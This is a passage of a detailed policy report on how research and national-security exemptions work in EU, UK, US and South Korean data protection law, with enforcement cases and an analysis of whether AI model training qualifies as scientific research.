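# Research and national-security exemptions in data protection law, and what their record suggests for AI training

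## How research and national-security exemptions work

Data protection law limits what organisations may do with personal data, information relating to a person who is or could be identified. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is called the controller, and is responsible for that use. Controllers generally need a legal ground such as consent, must tell people what they are doing with the data, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They also may not use data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, a rule called purpose limitation.

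Most data protection laws include exemptions for medical researchers and intelligence agencies, who would struggle to work under all the duties these laws impose. A research exemption removes or relaxes data protection duties when data are used for research, usually on condition that safeguards are in place. A national-security exemption either excludes security work from the law or lets the state suspend parts of the law for that work. Legislators are now writing exemptions for AI training too, so it matters how the older ones work.

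### The parts of an exemption

Suppose a hospital wants to give a university the records of 40,000 former patients for a study of heart failure. The US health privacy rule, issued under the 1996 statute HIPAA, would normally require a signed authorisation from each patient. Under 45 CFR 164.512(i) (eCFR), a review board may waive this requirement if the privacy risk is minimal and the research "could not practicably be conducted" without the waiver. The researchers must have a plan to protect the identifying details and destroy them as early as they can, and must give written assurances about reuse. Before releasing any records, the hospital must have documentation of the waiver signed by the board's chair or a member the chair designates.

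Every exemption has the same four parts:

- a duty that it lifts (here, the patient's authorisation)
- an activity that qualifies (research)
- a safeguard in return (the plan and the written assurances)
- someone who checks (the board)

An exemption can lift a duty without setting safeguards in its place. Further down the same section, paragraph (k)(2) allows the hospital to give records to authorised federal officials for lawful intelligence and other national-security activities. It lifts the same duty but requires no board review, waiver document or destruction plan. Any such safeguards have to come from intelligence law, in which the hospital plays no part.

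The Common Rule, which governs US federally supported research with people, has a comparable gap. Its definition of research, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, excludes authorised operational activities in support of security missions, "as determined by each agency". The agency that benefits from the exclusion therefore also decides what it covers.

### The main regimes

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has no single research exemption. It spreads the relief over several articles:

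- Article 5(1)(b) lets a controller reuse data for scientific research without testing whether the new purpose fits the old one. This is the presumption of compatibility.
- Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage if the data serve only research or similar purposes.
- Article 9(2)(j) opens up special category data, such as health or ethnicity, where EU or national law authorises the research.
- Article 14(5)(b) excuses researchers who got the data from someone else from informing each person, if doing so would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research.
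- Article 17(3)(d) allows a controller to refuse erasure where it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- Article 21(6) preserves the right to object, except where the research is necessary for a public-interest task.
- Article 89 sets the price, which is appropriate safeguards and above all using no more data than necessary. It also lets national law cut back the rights of access, rectification, restriction and objection.

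Researchers can sometimes refuse a request to erase personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, gives an example in its plain-language summary, *Scientific research* (2026). An institute is studying the history of an open-source program, and a developer who has changed their first name asks it to erase the old one. The institute may refuse, because altering the historical record would defeat the study.

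None of this gives a controller permission to use the data. The controller still needs a legal basis, and the board's fuller draft, EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), warns that a use can be compatible with the original purpose and still be unlawful. One available basis is legitimate interest, which allows use without consent if the rights of the people concerned do not override the controller's interest. The draft gives research, including commercial research, significant weight in that balance. It also offers six factors for judging whether work is genuinely scientific. The controller applies them itself and must be able to justify its conclusion if a regulator asks.

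US law works differently because each rule has its own trigger. According to *Research*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), HIPAA's research conditions apply to "covered entities", mainly health-care providers, insurers and the clearinghouses that process their claims, regardless of who funds the research. The companion section on data formats, eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, adds two ways to release data without a waiver. A hospital can release de-identified data freely. It can also release a "limited data set", which lacks names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates and towns, if the recipient signs a data use agreement.

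The Common Rule covers only research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or regulates. It requires review by an institutional review board (IRB) but exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. A private company that takes no federal money and copies posts from a patients' forum will usually fall outside both rules, so it needs no research exemption from them. State privacy law may still apply.

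The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's structure after leaving the EU but has since loosened some of the wording. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, scientific research means any research "that can reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not. That definition and the Act's new safeguards took full effect on 5 February 2026. Under the safeguards, researchers may not rely on the exemption if their work is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Nor may they use it to make decisions about particular individuals, unless the purposes include medical research that an ethics committee has approved. An older schedule, *Exemptions etc from the UK GDPR* (2018), removes the rights of access, rectification, restriction and objection where they would "prevent or seriously impair" the research. The UK regulator, the ICO, points out that the exception to the duty to inform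 people does not cover data that researchers collected from them directly.

South Korea's *Personal Information Protection Act* (Korea Legislation Research Institute English text, 2023) lets any controller use pseudonymised data for scientific research without consent. Pseudonymised data have codes in place of names, but someone with the key or other information can still link them to people. The controller must store the key separately, keep records and never try to identify anyone. If it identifies someone by accident, it must stop using the data and destroy the identifying information. Only a designated institution may combine pseudonymised data from different controllers.

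| Regime | Duty lifted | Activity that qualifies | Safeguard in return | Who checks | Whom it binds, and whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Compatibility test, storage limit, some notices, erasure, some objections | Scientific or historical research, statistics, public-interest archiving | Data minimisation, with anonymous or pseudonymised data where possible | The controller, then a regulator if one investigates | Binds public bodies and private firms. Leaves out states' own national-security work. |
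| UK GDPR and 2018 Act | As in the EU, plus access, rectification and restriction | Any research reasonably described as scientific, and the other EU purposes | Data minimisation, no likely substantial harm, limits on decisions about individuals | The controller, then the ICO | Binds public bodies and private firms. The intelligence services have a separate regime. |
| HIPAA (US) | Patient authorisation | Research, whoever pays | Plan to protect and destroy identifiers, or a data use agreement | IRB or privacy board for waivers | Binds providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors. Leaves out most apps, websites and AI firms. |
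| Common Rule (US) | Consent, or in exempt categories most of the rule | Systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge | Minimised risk, privacy protection | IRB, with agency heads deciding what the rule covers | Binds federally conducted, funded or regulated research. Leaves out private firms without that link, and security operations. |
| Personal Information Protection Act (South Korea) | Consent, some notices, access, correction, deletion | Statistics, scientific research (privately funded too), public-interest archiving | Pseudonymisation, separate key, records, ban on re-identifying | The controller, or a designated institution for combined data | Binds public bodies, firms and individuals who keep files for work. Leaves out private record-keeping and much security analysis. |

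The exemptions differ most in who checks their use. Under the US rules, a board reviews the request before the researcher gets the data, at least where the researcher needs a waiver. In Europe and South Korea, the controller usually makes the initial decision alone, and an outsider reviews it only if something prompts an inquiry.

### Why lawmakers grant exemptions

The best scientific argument for research exemptions is consent bias, which arises because people who agree to take part in a study differ from those who don't, or whom nobody manages to ask. Nurses for the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network sought consent from stroke patients, and in 2004 Jack Tu and colleagues reported that the nurses had enrolled only 39% of eligible patients in the first phase and 51% in the second. About 7% of the enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with about 22% of the others, so a study of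 the consenting patients alone would have made stroke look far less deadly than it is. Many of the patients who weren't enrolled were too ill to answer, or had died or gone home before a nurse reached them, and few had refused.

Registries are standing databases meant to record every case of a disease or every resident of a country, and their value depends on being complete. The GDPR's preamble specifically names them as a source of knowledge that can improve people's lives.

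Some questions also can't be answered without research exemptions. In 2002 Kreesten Madsen and colleagues tested whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. They linked Danish national registers covering all 537,303 children born in the country between 1991 and 1998, and found no higher risk among the vaccinated. Danish law lets researchers use such registers without asking each family. The study needed a very large population because only 738 of the children had an autism-spectrum diagnosis. Asking for consent could also have biased the results, since parents who blamed the vaccine might have answered differently from parents who didn't.

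These arguments mainly justify lifting a duty when it would spoil the result or make the study impossible, and several of the legal tests above set nearly that standard. They give much weaker support to a project that could have asked people but found it expensive. The EDPB's draft also mentions a constitutional argument, that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science alongside the right to data protection. This argument applies to a wider range of work, but it doesn't establish how much each right should yield.

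### How personal data get into an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. To build one, a developer gathers a huge collection of text, images and other material, such as web pages, books, computer code, licensed archives and, at some companies, users' own conversations. Software removes duplicates and junk and cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more likely. The developer then trains it further on sample answers and on graded attempts at tasks. Personal data enter during the initial collection, mostly as a by-product, because the web is full of staff pages, court judgments, obituaries and posts about illnesses. Filters can catch phone numbers fairly well, but they are worse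 at spotting a paragraph in which a recognisable person describes a divorce. The developer has no contact with most of these people, so consent and individual notice are difficult. Erasure is also difficult because the weights contain no separate entry for each person, yet the model can still reproduce some of its training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

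### Four ways to stretch an exemption

Stretching an exemption means using it for an activity, purpose or recipient that falls outside its text or the reason given for it, whether or not a court found this unlawful. There are four main ways to do it.

*Widening the activity* means treating something as research when it isn't. The EDPB's draft gives the example of a retailer that analyses its online customers to plan its marketing. The company publishes nothing and adds nothing to general knowledge, so the research rules don't apply, even if staff call the work research.

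*Widening the purpose* starts with real research, but the data, or something built from them, then go to a use or recipient that the exemption was not meant for. The GDPR partly guards against this, because a controller that moves data from research to an unrelated purpose must carry out the compatibility test that it could skip for research.

*Reclassifying the data* means arguing that they are no longer personal. Under HIPAA, the privacy rule stops applying to data once a hospital has removed eighteen kinds of identifier, provided the hospital doesn't know of a way to identify anyone from what remains. South Korea's statute still treats pseudonymised data as personal information, so its ban on re-identification applies to anyone who uses them under the research exemption.

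*Weakening the check* means giving the reviewer less power, independence or information without changing the text of the exemption. Some of this is done for efficiency. The Common Rule lets a single experienced reviewer approve certain minimal-risk studies, though only the full board can reject one. HIPAA lets a hospital rely on waiver documents that look correct, if it is reasonable to do so. Both shortcuts are defensible for low-risk work, but they assume that someone has judged the risk correctly.

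Reclassifying probably removes the most protection in one step, because the safeguards can disappear along with the duties. A European company that overstates its claim to be doing research still accepts that it owes safeguards. A weakened check is the hardest to detect from outside, because a working check would normally reveal the other three.

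## What the law counts as research

A controller can widen the activity only as far as the definition of research allows, and most data protection laws define research loosely. The GDPR's articles don't define it. The closest thing to a definition is Recital 159, a paragraph in the preamble that judges may use to interpret the articles but that creates no rule of its own. It calls for scientific research to be interpreted "in a broad manner" and gives as examples technological development and demonstration, fundamental research, applied research and privately funded research.

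### Four definitions compared

Under Recital 159, privately funded projects can count as scientific research, but the recital doesn't explain what makes a project scientific. The EDPB addresses this in draft guidelines, which repeat its earlier view that the notion of scientific research "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning" and that a research project has to follow the methodological and ethical standards of its field. The European Commission has separately proposed defining scientific research in the GDPR itself.

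The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and HIPAA uses the same words. This test depends on what the investigators intend. For example, a hospital might count infections on its wards before and after introducing a new handwashing routine. This is quality improvement if the managers only want to know whether to keep the routine, but research if they want to find out whether it works in hospitals generally, even though the nurses collect the same data in the same way. Intent is harder to determine when a company runs an experiment for internal purposes and academics help to publish it, as with Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions.

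In Europe, classifying work as research mostly loosens the rules that apply to it, so controllers have a reason to claim the label. In the United States, the Common Rule subjects research to ethics review and consent requirements, so institutions often have a reason to avoid the label. HIPAA creates a similar incentive, because a hospital can use its records for its own quality improvement without patient authorisation. A vague definition of research will therefore tend to produce too many claims of research in Europe and too few in the United States.

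South Korea's definition is the shortest. In KLRI's English text, scientific research means "research that applies scientific methods", followed by nearly the same list as in Recital 159, including privately funded research. The definition sets no condition on the work's purpose or on who learns from it. A firm that builds a product on its customers' messages, as the maker of the South Korean chatbot Iruda did, can plausibly argue that its engineers use scientific methods.

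The UK used to rely on Recital 159 too, but it had no legal force, according to a briefing from UEA's law school. Section 67 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a definition of research to the text of the UK GDPR. Ministers brought it into force in February 2026 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*.

"Any research that can reasonably be described as scientific" is a low bar, since a description can be reasonable without being the best one available. But the section covers technological development only so far as it can itself reasonably be described as scientific, and a public-health study must also be in the public interest. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, funding and commercial aims cease to matter only once the work qualifies as scientific research.

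The ICO's draft guidance proposes a more detailed test with four elements, according to the law firm Hunton (2026): a scientific objective, a scientific method, uncertainty and transferability. Skilled staff and recognised methods count in a project's favour, while causing harm or merely replicating existing technology counts against it. In the ICO's example, a technology company trying to reduce bias in its facial recognition algorithms is doing research if it seeks a genuine improvement, follows ethical standards and documents its process.

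The ICO's criteria closely resemble those in the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's handbook for measuring spending on research and development, which the EDPB also cites. Statisticians wrote the manual to cover industrial development as well as laboratory science, so it is a good guide to whether a company does research. But it was never meant to settle how much privacy people should give up for that research.

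The four definitions differ on borderline cases. A streaming service might, for example, randomly assign two million subscribers to an old or a new recommendation algorithm to see which keeps them watching longer. South Korea's definition probably covers this experiment, because a randomised trial is a scientific method. The UK's might, depending on how much weight a court gives to "reasonably". The American definition probably doesn't, since the company wants to know about its own product. The EDPB's six factors would count heavily against treating the experiment as research if the company kept the results to itself.

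### The EDPB's six factors

According to DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026), the EDPB announced guidelines in 2021, during the pandemic, but nothing followed for several years. The board adopted the draft on 15 April 2026. Two of the draft's worked examples involve a commercial company analysing data about people, with opposite results. In one, a fictional start-up called GSPM AI works with a university to study bias in generative AI models. The other is the retailer's marketing analysis mentioned earlier.

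| Factor | What the board looks for | AI start-up | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A systematic plan with a hypothesis, or a stated objective if the work is exploratory | The funder requires established scientific methods | The board makes no specific finding |
| Ethics | Adherence to the field's ethical standards, including those on consent to take part and on oversight | The university's ethics board reviews the project | No independent review |
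| Verifiability | Results that others can check and criticise, shared now or later, with allowance for trade secrets | The partners publish a peer-reviewed paper | The company shares nothing |
| Independence | Qualified researchers who are free to choose questions and methods and to publish | Researchers choose the methods and hypotheses, and university staff take part | Marketing staff do the work |
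| Objectives | An aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, alongside any commercial aim | Other researchers benefit from the published results | The aim is solely commercial |
| Contribution | Potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in novel ways | The board makes no specific finding | No apparent potential |

If a project meets all six factors, the controller may presume that it is scientific research. If it misses one or more, the controller must be able to justify calling it research, which is easier the more factors it meets. In practice, a regulator who doubts a project that meets all six would probably have to identify a missing factor. The controller still needs evidence for all six, because the GDPR makes controllers responsible for proving their own compliance. EDPB guidelines do not bind courts, so a judge could reject the presumption.

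The board never explains how the start-up meets the sixth factor, but it still accepts the project as research. It also doesn't suggest that the retailer's analysis is unsystematic, and a good marketing department may well test hypotheses with more data than most academics have. The method factor therefore does little to distinguish the two companies. The difference comes mainly from independence, outside review and whether anyone else can see the results.

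In a third, easier example, a pharmaceutical company runs a clinical trial of a drug for a rare disease. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and the company hires qualified researchers and publishes the results in a journal. The trial counts as research even though the company hopes to sell the drug.

The board also counts some work beyond individual studies as research. One example is a public agency that runs a database of pseudonymised records on school pupils, including teachers' notes on their behaviour and wellbeing. The agency's work counts as research because the law gives access only to qualified researchers who have a detailed plan and will make their results public. They work in a secure data environment, a computing system that lets them analyse the data without taking copies away. In another example, an institute recruits a standing panel of survey respondents for social scientists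 to question.

Preparatory work can qualify too, such as finding potential participants or filtering, labelling and pseudonymising data. The board requires this work to have a clear scientific objective, which the controller must judge by the same six factors. Otherwise a company could describe almost any data cleaning as preparation for a future study.

The consultation on the draft closed on 25 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026). The board does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the factors may still change.

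### Trento's street cameras

Regulators had to decide what counts as research well before the board produced its factors. In January 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined the city of Trento €50,000 over two AI projects that the city had treated as scientific research. Rappler reported that Trento was the first local administration in Italy penalized over data from AI tools.

Statewatch's *Italy* describes both projects. MARVEL took images from the city's existing security cameras and sound from microphones the city put up in the streets, including six devices installed in February 2023. Software then searched the material for events that might threaten public security. A Greek research foundation coordinated the project, which received almost €6 million from the EU, including €210,000 for Trento. PROTECTOR combined camera footage with hateful messages from social media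 to identify threats to places of worship. It received €1.8 million from the EU's Internal Security Fund.

The city of Trento had some grounds for calling the MARVEL project research, since the money came from an EU research programme and the partners included professional researchers. The Garante rejected the claim anyway, partly because scientific research is not one of the city's institutional purposes. Public bodies generally need a law that gives them the task for which they use personal data, and the Garante found no adequate law in Trento's case.

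*Verso una città smart e dispotica*, Caso's (2024) commentary on the ruling, says the data was used to train AI software. According to the ruling, the city also had no legal basis for this use, which was more serious because the data could reveal crimes and religious beliefs. The street signs and website did not give passers-by the necessary details. The anonymisation was weak, and nobody had carried out an impact assessment, the advance study of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses. In PROTECTOR, the partners who received data included the Antwerp police and Bulgaria's interior ministry.

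The Garante ordered the city to delete the data but kept the fine low because it accepted that Trento had acted in good faith. The city could halve the fine by paying within 30 days. Almost two years later, a city councillor was still asking how the city had carried out the ruling (Comune di Trento, 2025).

The objection about institutional purposes would not stop a university, or a company founded to develop such software, from making the same recordings, although the other objections might. The EDPB's factors, by contrast, apply to any kind of organisation and look at what it is trying to achieve. Comune di Trento's project page gives MARVEL's main goal as analysing trends so that the system could send real-time alerts to the local police. That sounds more like building a surveillance tool than contributing to general knowledge, though a project can do both.

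### EU DisinfoLab and the Benalla affair

EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian non-profit that studies disinformation, had a stronger claim. In July 2018 *Le Monde* revealed a scandal about Alexandre Benalla, an aide to the French president, and Twitter filled with posts about it. The organisation studied whether a small group of very active accounts had inflated the debate, drawing on data about 55,000 Twitter users and sorting more than 3,300 accounts into four political communities. It posted some spreadsheets of the underlying data online, and Nicolas Vanderbiest, the volunteer who did much of the analysis, posted others on his own initiative. The published data included users' self-written profiles.

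The French regulator, the CNIL, received more than 230 complaints and enquiries. The Belgian regulator led the case because the organisation was based in Belgium, and the CNIL had to approve the outcome. The Belgian regulator first proposed only a warning and a reprimand. The CNIL objected that the number of complaints, the sensitivity of the data and the seriousness of the breaches warranted a fine.

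The defendants claimed exemptions for research and for journalism, either of which could have excused them from notifying each user in advance. The Autorité de protection des données, in its *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), accepted that the study had a scientific purpose and that EU DisinfoLab could in principle use the research exemption, since developing methods for tracing disinformation was part of its mission. It made no difference that the organisation was not a university, or that the study did not review earlier work, which Vanderbiest said did not yet exist in the field.

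The authority nevertheless refused the research exemption because the safeguards were missing. EU DisinfoLab had no record of its data processing and had published no privacy policy explaining how it handled the data and how far it had disguised people's identities. It pointed to five press interviews in which one of its directors had announced the study, but the authority replied that these did not provide the information the GDPR requires or direct people to any document that did.

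The journalism exemption, however, did apply to the study itself. The Autorité de protection des données accepted that notifying users in advance could have compromised the study and its publication. It reasoned that someone making a scientific claim owes readers more openness about method than a journalist, who can cite a data-analysis tool without explaining how it handles people's data. The organisation still needed an impact assessment under either exemption, and it had none. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties, lists fines of €2,700 for EU DisinfoLab and €1,200 for the researcher.

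The Belgian ruling treats the safeguards as a condition of the exemption, so a scientific project can still lose it if the researchers have done none of the paperwork. This may seem harsh on an organisation as small as EU DisinfoLab, but a privacy policy costs little, and the 3,300 people whose politics it had labelled had no other way to learn what was happening. Neither Trento nor EU DisinfoLab lost because a regulator judged its methods unscientific, at least according to published accounts of the Trento ruling. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a broad definition of research need not exempt every project if regulators enforce the conditions that come with it.

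### Should the definition be broad or narrow?

Supporters of a broad definition point out that companies do a lot of science. Drug firms run clinical trials, and a definition that excluded them would block some of the research that patients most need. Sometimes only a company has the data to answer a question. *Proposals for amendments and additions to the draft Guidelines 1/2026* (2026), a response to the consultation, suggests adding the example of a firm that makes hospital management software. The firm collects pseudonymised data from several client hospitals to find out why doctors are slow to diagnose rare diseases. It brings in academic epidemiologists, writes a protocol and submits the project for independent ethics review. It's hard to see why this should count for less than the same study run by a university.

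Companies also want predictability. The think tank CIPL (2026), which works closely with industry, welcomed the draft because countries still interpret "research" differently, and it says commercial projects are among those that need clear rules. A company that runs one study in eight countries has a problem if regulators disagree about whether the study counts as research.

The opposite worry is that almost any product development can pass for research. The streaming service in the earlier example has a hypothesis, a control group and a measurable result, and its engineers may have doctorates. If method and qualifications were enough, most large technology companies could claim the exemption for much of their ordinary work, and users would lose protection without society learning anything. South Korea's definition is the most exposed to this problem because its only test is method. The EDPB's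 sixth factor, applying existing knowledge in novel ways, has a similar weakness because it fairly describes what most product teams do.

A company might also pay to satisfy the factors. The retailer could hire a statistician, set up an ethics panel and publish a short paper on shopping habits, while using the full analysis for marketing. The EDPB would presumably answer that the marketing is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. That is right in principle, but a regulator would have to look inside the company to find out where the study ended and the marketing began.

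None of the four definitions excludes companies, and on balance the case against excluding them seems strong. Who pays for a project is a poor guide to whether it is science, as Trento's publicly funded cameras show. Sharing the results is a better test, because it is harder to fake than a method section and gives the public something in return for the duties the law has lifted. The EDPB's draft weakens this test, though, by letting researchers share results at some future time and hold back trade secrets, without setting a deadline or saying how much they may withhold. A company that promises to publish eventually could therefore claim the third factor for years, and a regulator would have little basis to object unless it had asked for a publication plan at the start.

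## Whether training an AI model counts as research

The start-up in the EDPB's example studies bias in AI models, so the example doesn't settle whether building a model is also research. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026), the board's draft guidelines apply to "research that relies on AI". That phrase is a better fit for a hospital that uses a model to read scans than for the company that made the model.

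If training an AI model counts as research, the GDPR relaxes its rules on reusing, storing and erasing personal data. The developer still needs a legal basis, but data protection authorities have confirmed that AI development can rely on legitimate interest, according to the *Explanatory Note* (2026), a working paper for the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws. Research status therefore matters mainly for the rules on reuse, storage and erasure.

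### The argument that it does

Set out in full, the case for calling training research goes like this:

1. Scientific research includes technological development.
2. Training a model tests hypotheses and produces new knowledge.
3. A commercial aim does not stop work from being research.
4. So training an AI model is scientific research.

Recital 159 supports the premise about technological development, but only some development qualifies, as the UK's 2025 Act makes explicit. The *Frascati Manual* has a more useful test, which counts development work as R&D if it produces additional knowledge on the way to a new product and excludes routine changes. By that test, a developer that tries an untested architecture is doing R&D, while one that updates last year's model with this year's web pages mostly isn't, even though both may use the same personal data.

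The way developers prepare for a large training run supports the claim about hypotheses. They usually train a series of small models first, changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect on the error rate. They then extrapolate to predict how well the large model will do. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computing power. The full run tested those predictions, which could have failed.

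A sceptic can reply that engineers also predict how a bridge will perform, and nobody calls the finished bridge an experiment. On this view, the small training runs are research, and the large run is construction that uses their results. The small runs need far less data, so a regulator could accept that they are research and still ask why the exemption should cover all the data collected.

It also matters who gets the knowledge. In the same GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the make-up of its training data and the training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI surely learned a great deal from the run, while outsiders learned that the prediction had held but not enough to repeat the work.

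A commercial aim does not stop a project from counting as research, and the EDPB, the UK Parliament and Recital 159 all support some version of this point. But this alone does not make AI training research. The drug company in the EDPB's example wants to make money, but its trial also has outside review and published results. An AI developer that relies on the comparison has to show what serves the same purpose in its own project.

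So the premises support a weaker conclusion, that some training is research. A developer whose training counts as research must still provide the safeguards, and EU DisinfoLab lost on that requirement.

### What courts and regulators have accepted

The nearest thing to a ruling on this question comes from copyright law. The Wolters Kluwer legal blog post *Mission without definition no more?* cites the dispute over LAION as one reason the lack of a definition of research has become pressing. LAION is a German non-profit that published a free dataset of links to billions of online images and their captions, which others used to train image generators. A photographer sued it for downloading one of his pictures to check it against its caption. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court decided that LAION could use the copyright exception for scientific research. The judges reasoned that building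 a dataset can be research if it is a step towards later knowledge, even though the dataset itself adds none. An appeal court upheld the outcome in December 2025.

The ruling helps AI developers because it allows research to include groundwork, but the help is limited. The judges relied on the fact that LAION gave its dataset away for any researcher to use. The case was also about copying a photograph, which raises different questions from using facts about a person's illness.

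In its 2024 guidance on AI development, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, lets developers whose purpose is scientific research describe that purpose less precisely than other developers must, since researchers often can't tell at the outset where their work will lead. The CNIL thus accepts that developing AI can be research, but treats this as a special case that the developer has to establish.

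### Three projects and six factors

The EDPB's six factors can help show whether a training project counts as research. The three projects below are hypothetical, and the conclusions about them are this report's own analysis, not rulings by the board or a court.

In the first case, a university trains a language model on public web pages. Its ethics board reviews the plan, and the university releases the weights, code, list of sources and filtering rules. In the second case, a company tests whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in non-standard English. Its staff analyse 50,000 pseudonymised user conversations and publish a paper with the method and aggregate results. In the third case, a company pretrains a frontier model for sale and keeps the data, methods and weights secret.

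| Factor | University model | Company's bias study | Secret pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Met | Met | Met for the small test runs, less clearly for the main run |
| Ethics | Met, if the board reviews the data as well as the model | Doubtful, since only employees review it | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Verifiability | Met | Partly met, since outsiders see the method but not the conversations | Not met |
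| Independence | Met | Depends on whether the staff may publish bad news | Not met, since managers decide what to build and what to disclose |
| Objectives | Met | Probably met, alongside a commercial aim | Doubtful |
| Contribution | Met | Met | Arguable, since the methods may be new but stay inside the company |

The university's model is research, and it differs from the commercial run in being verifiable and independent. Publishing the training data would make the work easiest to verify, but the data contain personal information about people who never heard of the project. EU DisinfoLab's critics objected to this sort of release. The university can get most of the benefit of full release by publishing its sources and filters and letting outside researchers inspect the data in a secure environment. Its ethics board might also miss this privacy problem, since a committee used to reviewing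 interviews and blood samples may see no participants in a collection of web pages.

Whether the bias study counts as research depends on the researchers' independence. Suppose they find that the chatbot gives dangerous advice to immigrants. If they can publish this finding without permission from the marketing or legal department, the study is probably research, even without a university partner. If a manager can stop them, the company loses the benefit of the board's presumption and has to justify calling the study research some other way. In either case, the research label covers only the study. The company will probably also want to retrain the chatbot on the same conversations, which is a new purpose that it must assess separately.

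The secret run fails on verifiability and independence, so a regulator should probably refuse to treat it as research. The company has some counterarguments. *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Processing Personal Data for Scientific Research* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes the factors as "indicative", so missing two of them doesn't automatically disqualify the run. The board's draft also allows for trade secrets and for sharing results later, and anyone can test the model once the company sells access to it.

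However, testing a finished model mostly shows how well the product works. It does not let outsiders check which choice of data or method produced the result, the knowledge that would add to science. The allowance for trade secrets is a better defence, but a company that withholds everything is asking for much more than an allowance. The case would be close, even with private weights, if the company committed to publishing its methods, a description of its data and its failed experiments by a fixed date.

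Informatics Europe, an association of university computing departments and research laboratories, has asked for something similar. It wants the EU to attach a "Reproducibility Mandate" to research exemptions, because the current reform does nothing about the "Replication Crisis" in AI development. For AI training, such a rule would probably be more useful than further refining the definition of "scientific".

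### The proposed Article 4(38)

The EU may soon settle part of this question by statute. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR, as Article 4(38), in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws.

Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, quotes the Commission's text, which covers "any research which can also support innovation", such as technological development and demonstration. The work must contribute to scientific knowledge or "apply existing knowledge in novel ways", aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field. It may also serve a commercial interest.

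The definition omits method, verifiability and independence, three of the EDPB's six factors. The secret pretraining run does worst on verifiability and independence. A company could say with some justification that its model applies existing knowledge in novel ways, and it could cite its mission statement to show a social aim. Ethical standards would be the main obstacle, and AI researchers have agreed on few standards for scraping personal data. The definition is also partly circular, because it describes scientific research as "any research" that meets the conditions.

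#### The Council's versions

The Council of the EU dropped the definition in its first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. The Presidency is the member state that chairs the Council's negotiations for six months. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, called this and the other deletions "welcome" in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi described the Commission's proposal as an attempt to expand the definition of research.

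EDRi had good reason to worry about a weak definition in a binding article. But deleting the definition would not have narrowed what counts as research, because Recital 159 would have remained and its scope would still have been unclear.

By April the definition was back. The Presidency explained in its note of 17 April that several delegations had asked for one, and that it had drawn on their contributions and on the guidelines the EDPB had adopted two days earlier. The new definition rested on five principles:

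- autonomy and independence
- contribution to the public interest and wellbeing
- development of scientific knowledge
- a methodical and systematic approach that follows ethical standards
- transparency and verifiable results

These are essentially the board's six factors, with method and ethics merged, but a statutory definition would bind courts, unlike the board's factors. It may also differ in substance, since the Presidency's summary includes developing scientific knowledge but not applying existing knowledge in novel ways, which is the phrase most useful to a product team. In the same draft, the Presidency removed a separate provision on legitimate interest for AI, partly because the GDPR is meant to be technology-neutral.

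The negotiations continued through the summer, with a fourth compromise text accompanied by the Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) in June. On 21 October the governments agreed their negotiating mandate (ST 14756/26), as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The mandate appears to keep a definition of research, judging by the *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* that Science Europe, an association of research funders and research institutions, published on 27 November. The statement welcomes the mandate's progress but asks for changes so that the definition recognises basic, exploratory and reproducibility research.

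That request matters for AI. Suppose a university repeats a company's published training run to check whether the claimed results hold. If they do, the university has neither discovered anything new nor applied existing knowledge in a new way, so a definition of research that requires one or the other could exclude the replication, even though it is some of the most useful work an outsider could do.

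#### Parliament's rival amendments

The European Parliament has two lead negotiators on the proposal, Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats. Their joint draft report of June 2026 left the Commission's definition of research largely in place, according to Wyber. They have since proposed opposing definitions. Salla's follows the OECD's approach to R&D, while Kaljurand's drops the sentence on commercial interests and limits research to autonomous work in the public interest. Other members want no definition at all.

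Several of the amendments would state explicitly that work on AI systems, from building them to checking their performance, can qualify as scientific research if it meets the rest of the definition. Rival amendments from the far left and the far right would exclude AI development and training. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October.

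The verdicts below on the three invented projects show how much depends on the choice. They are again the author's analysis, and those on the two negotiators' versions rely on Wyber's summaries.

| Version | University model | Company's bias study | Secret pretraining run |
|---|---|---|---|
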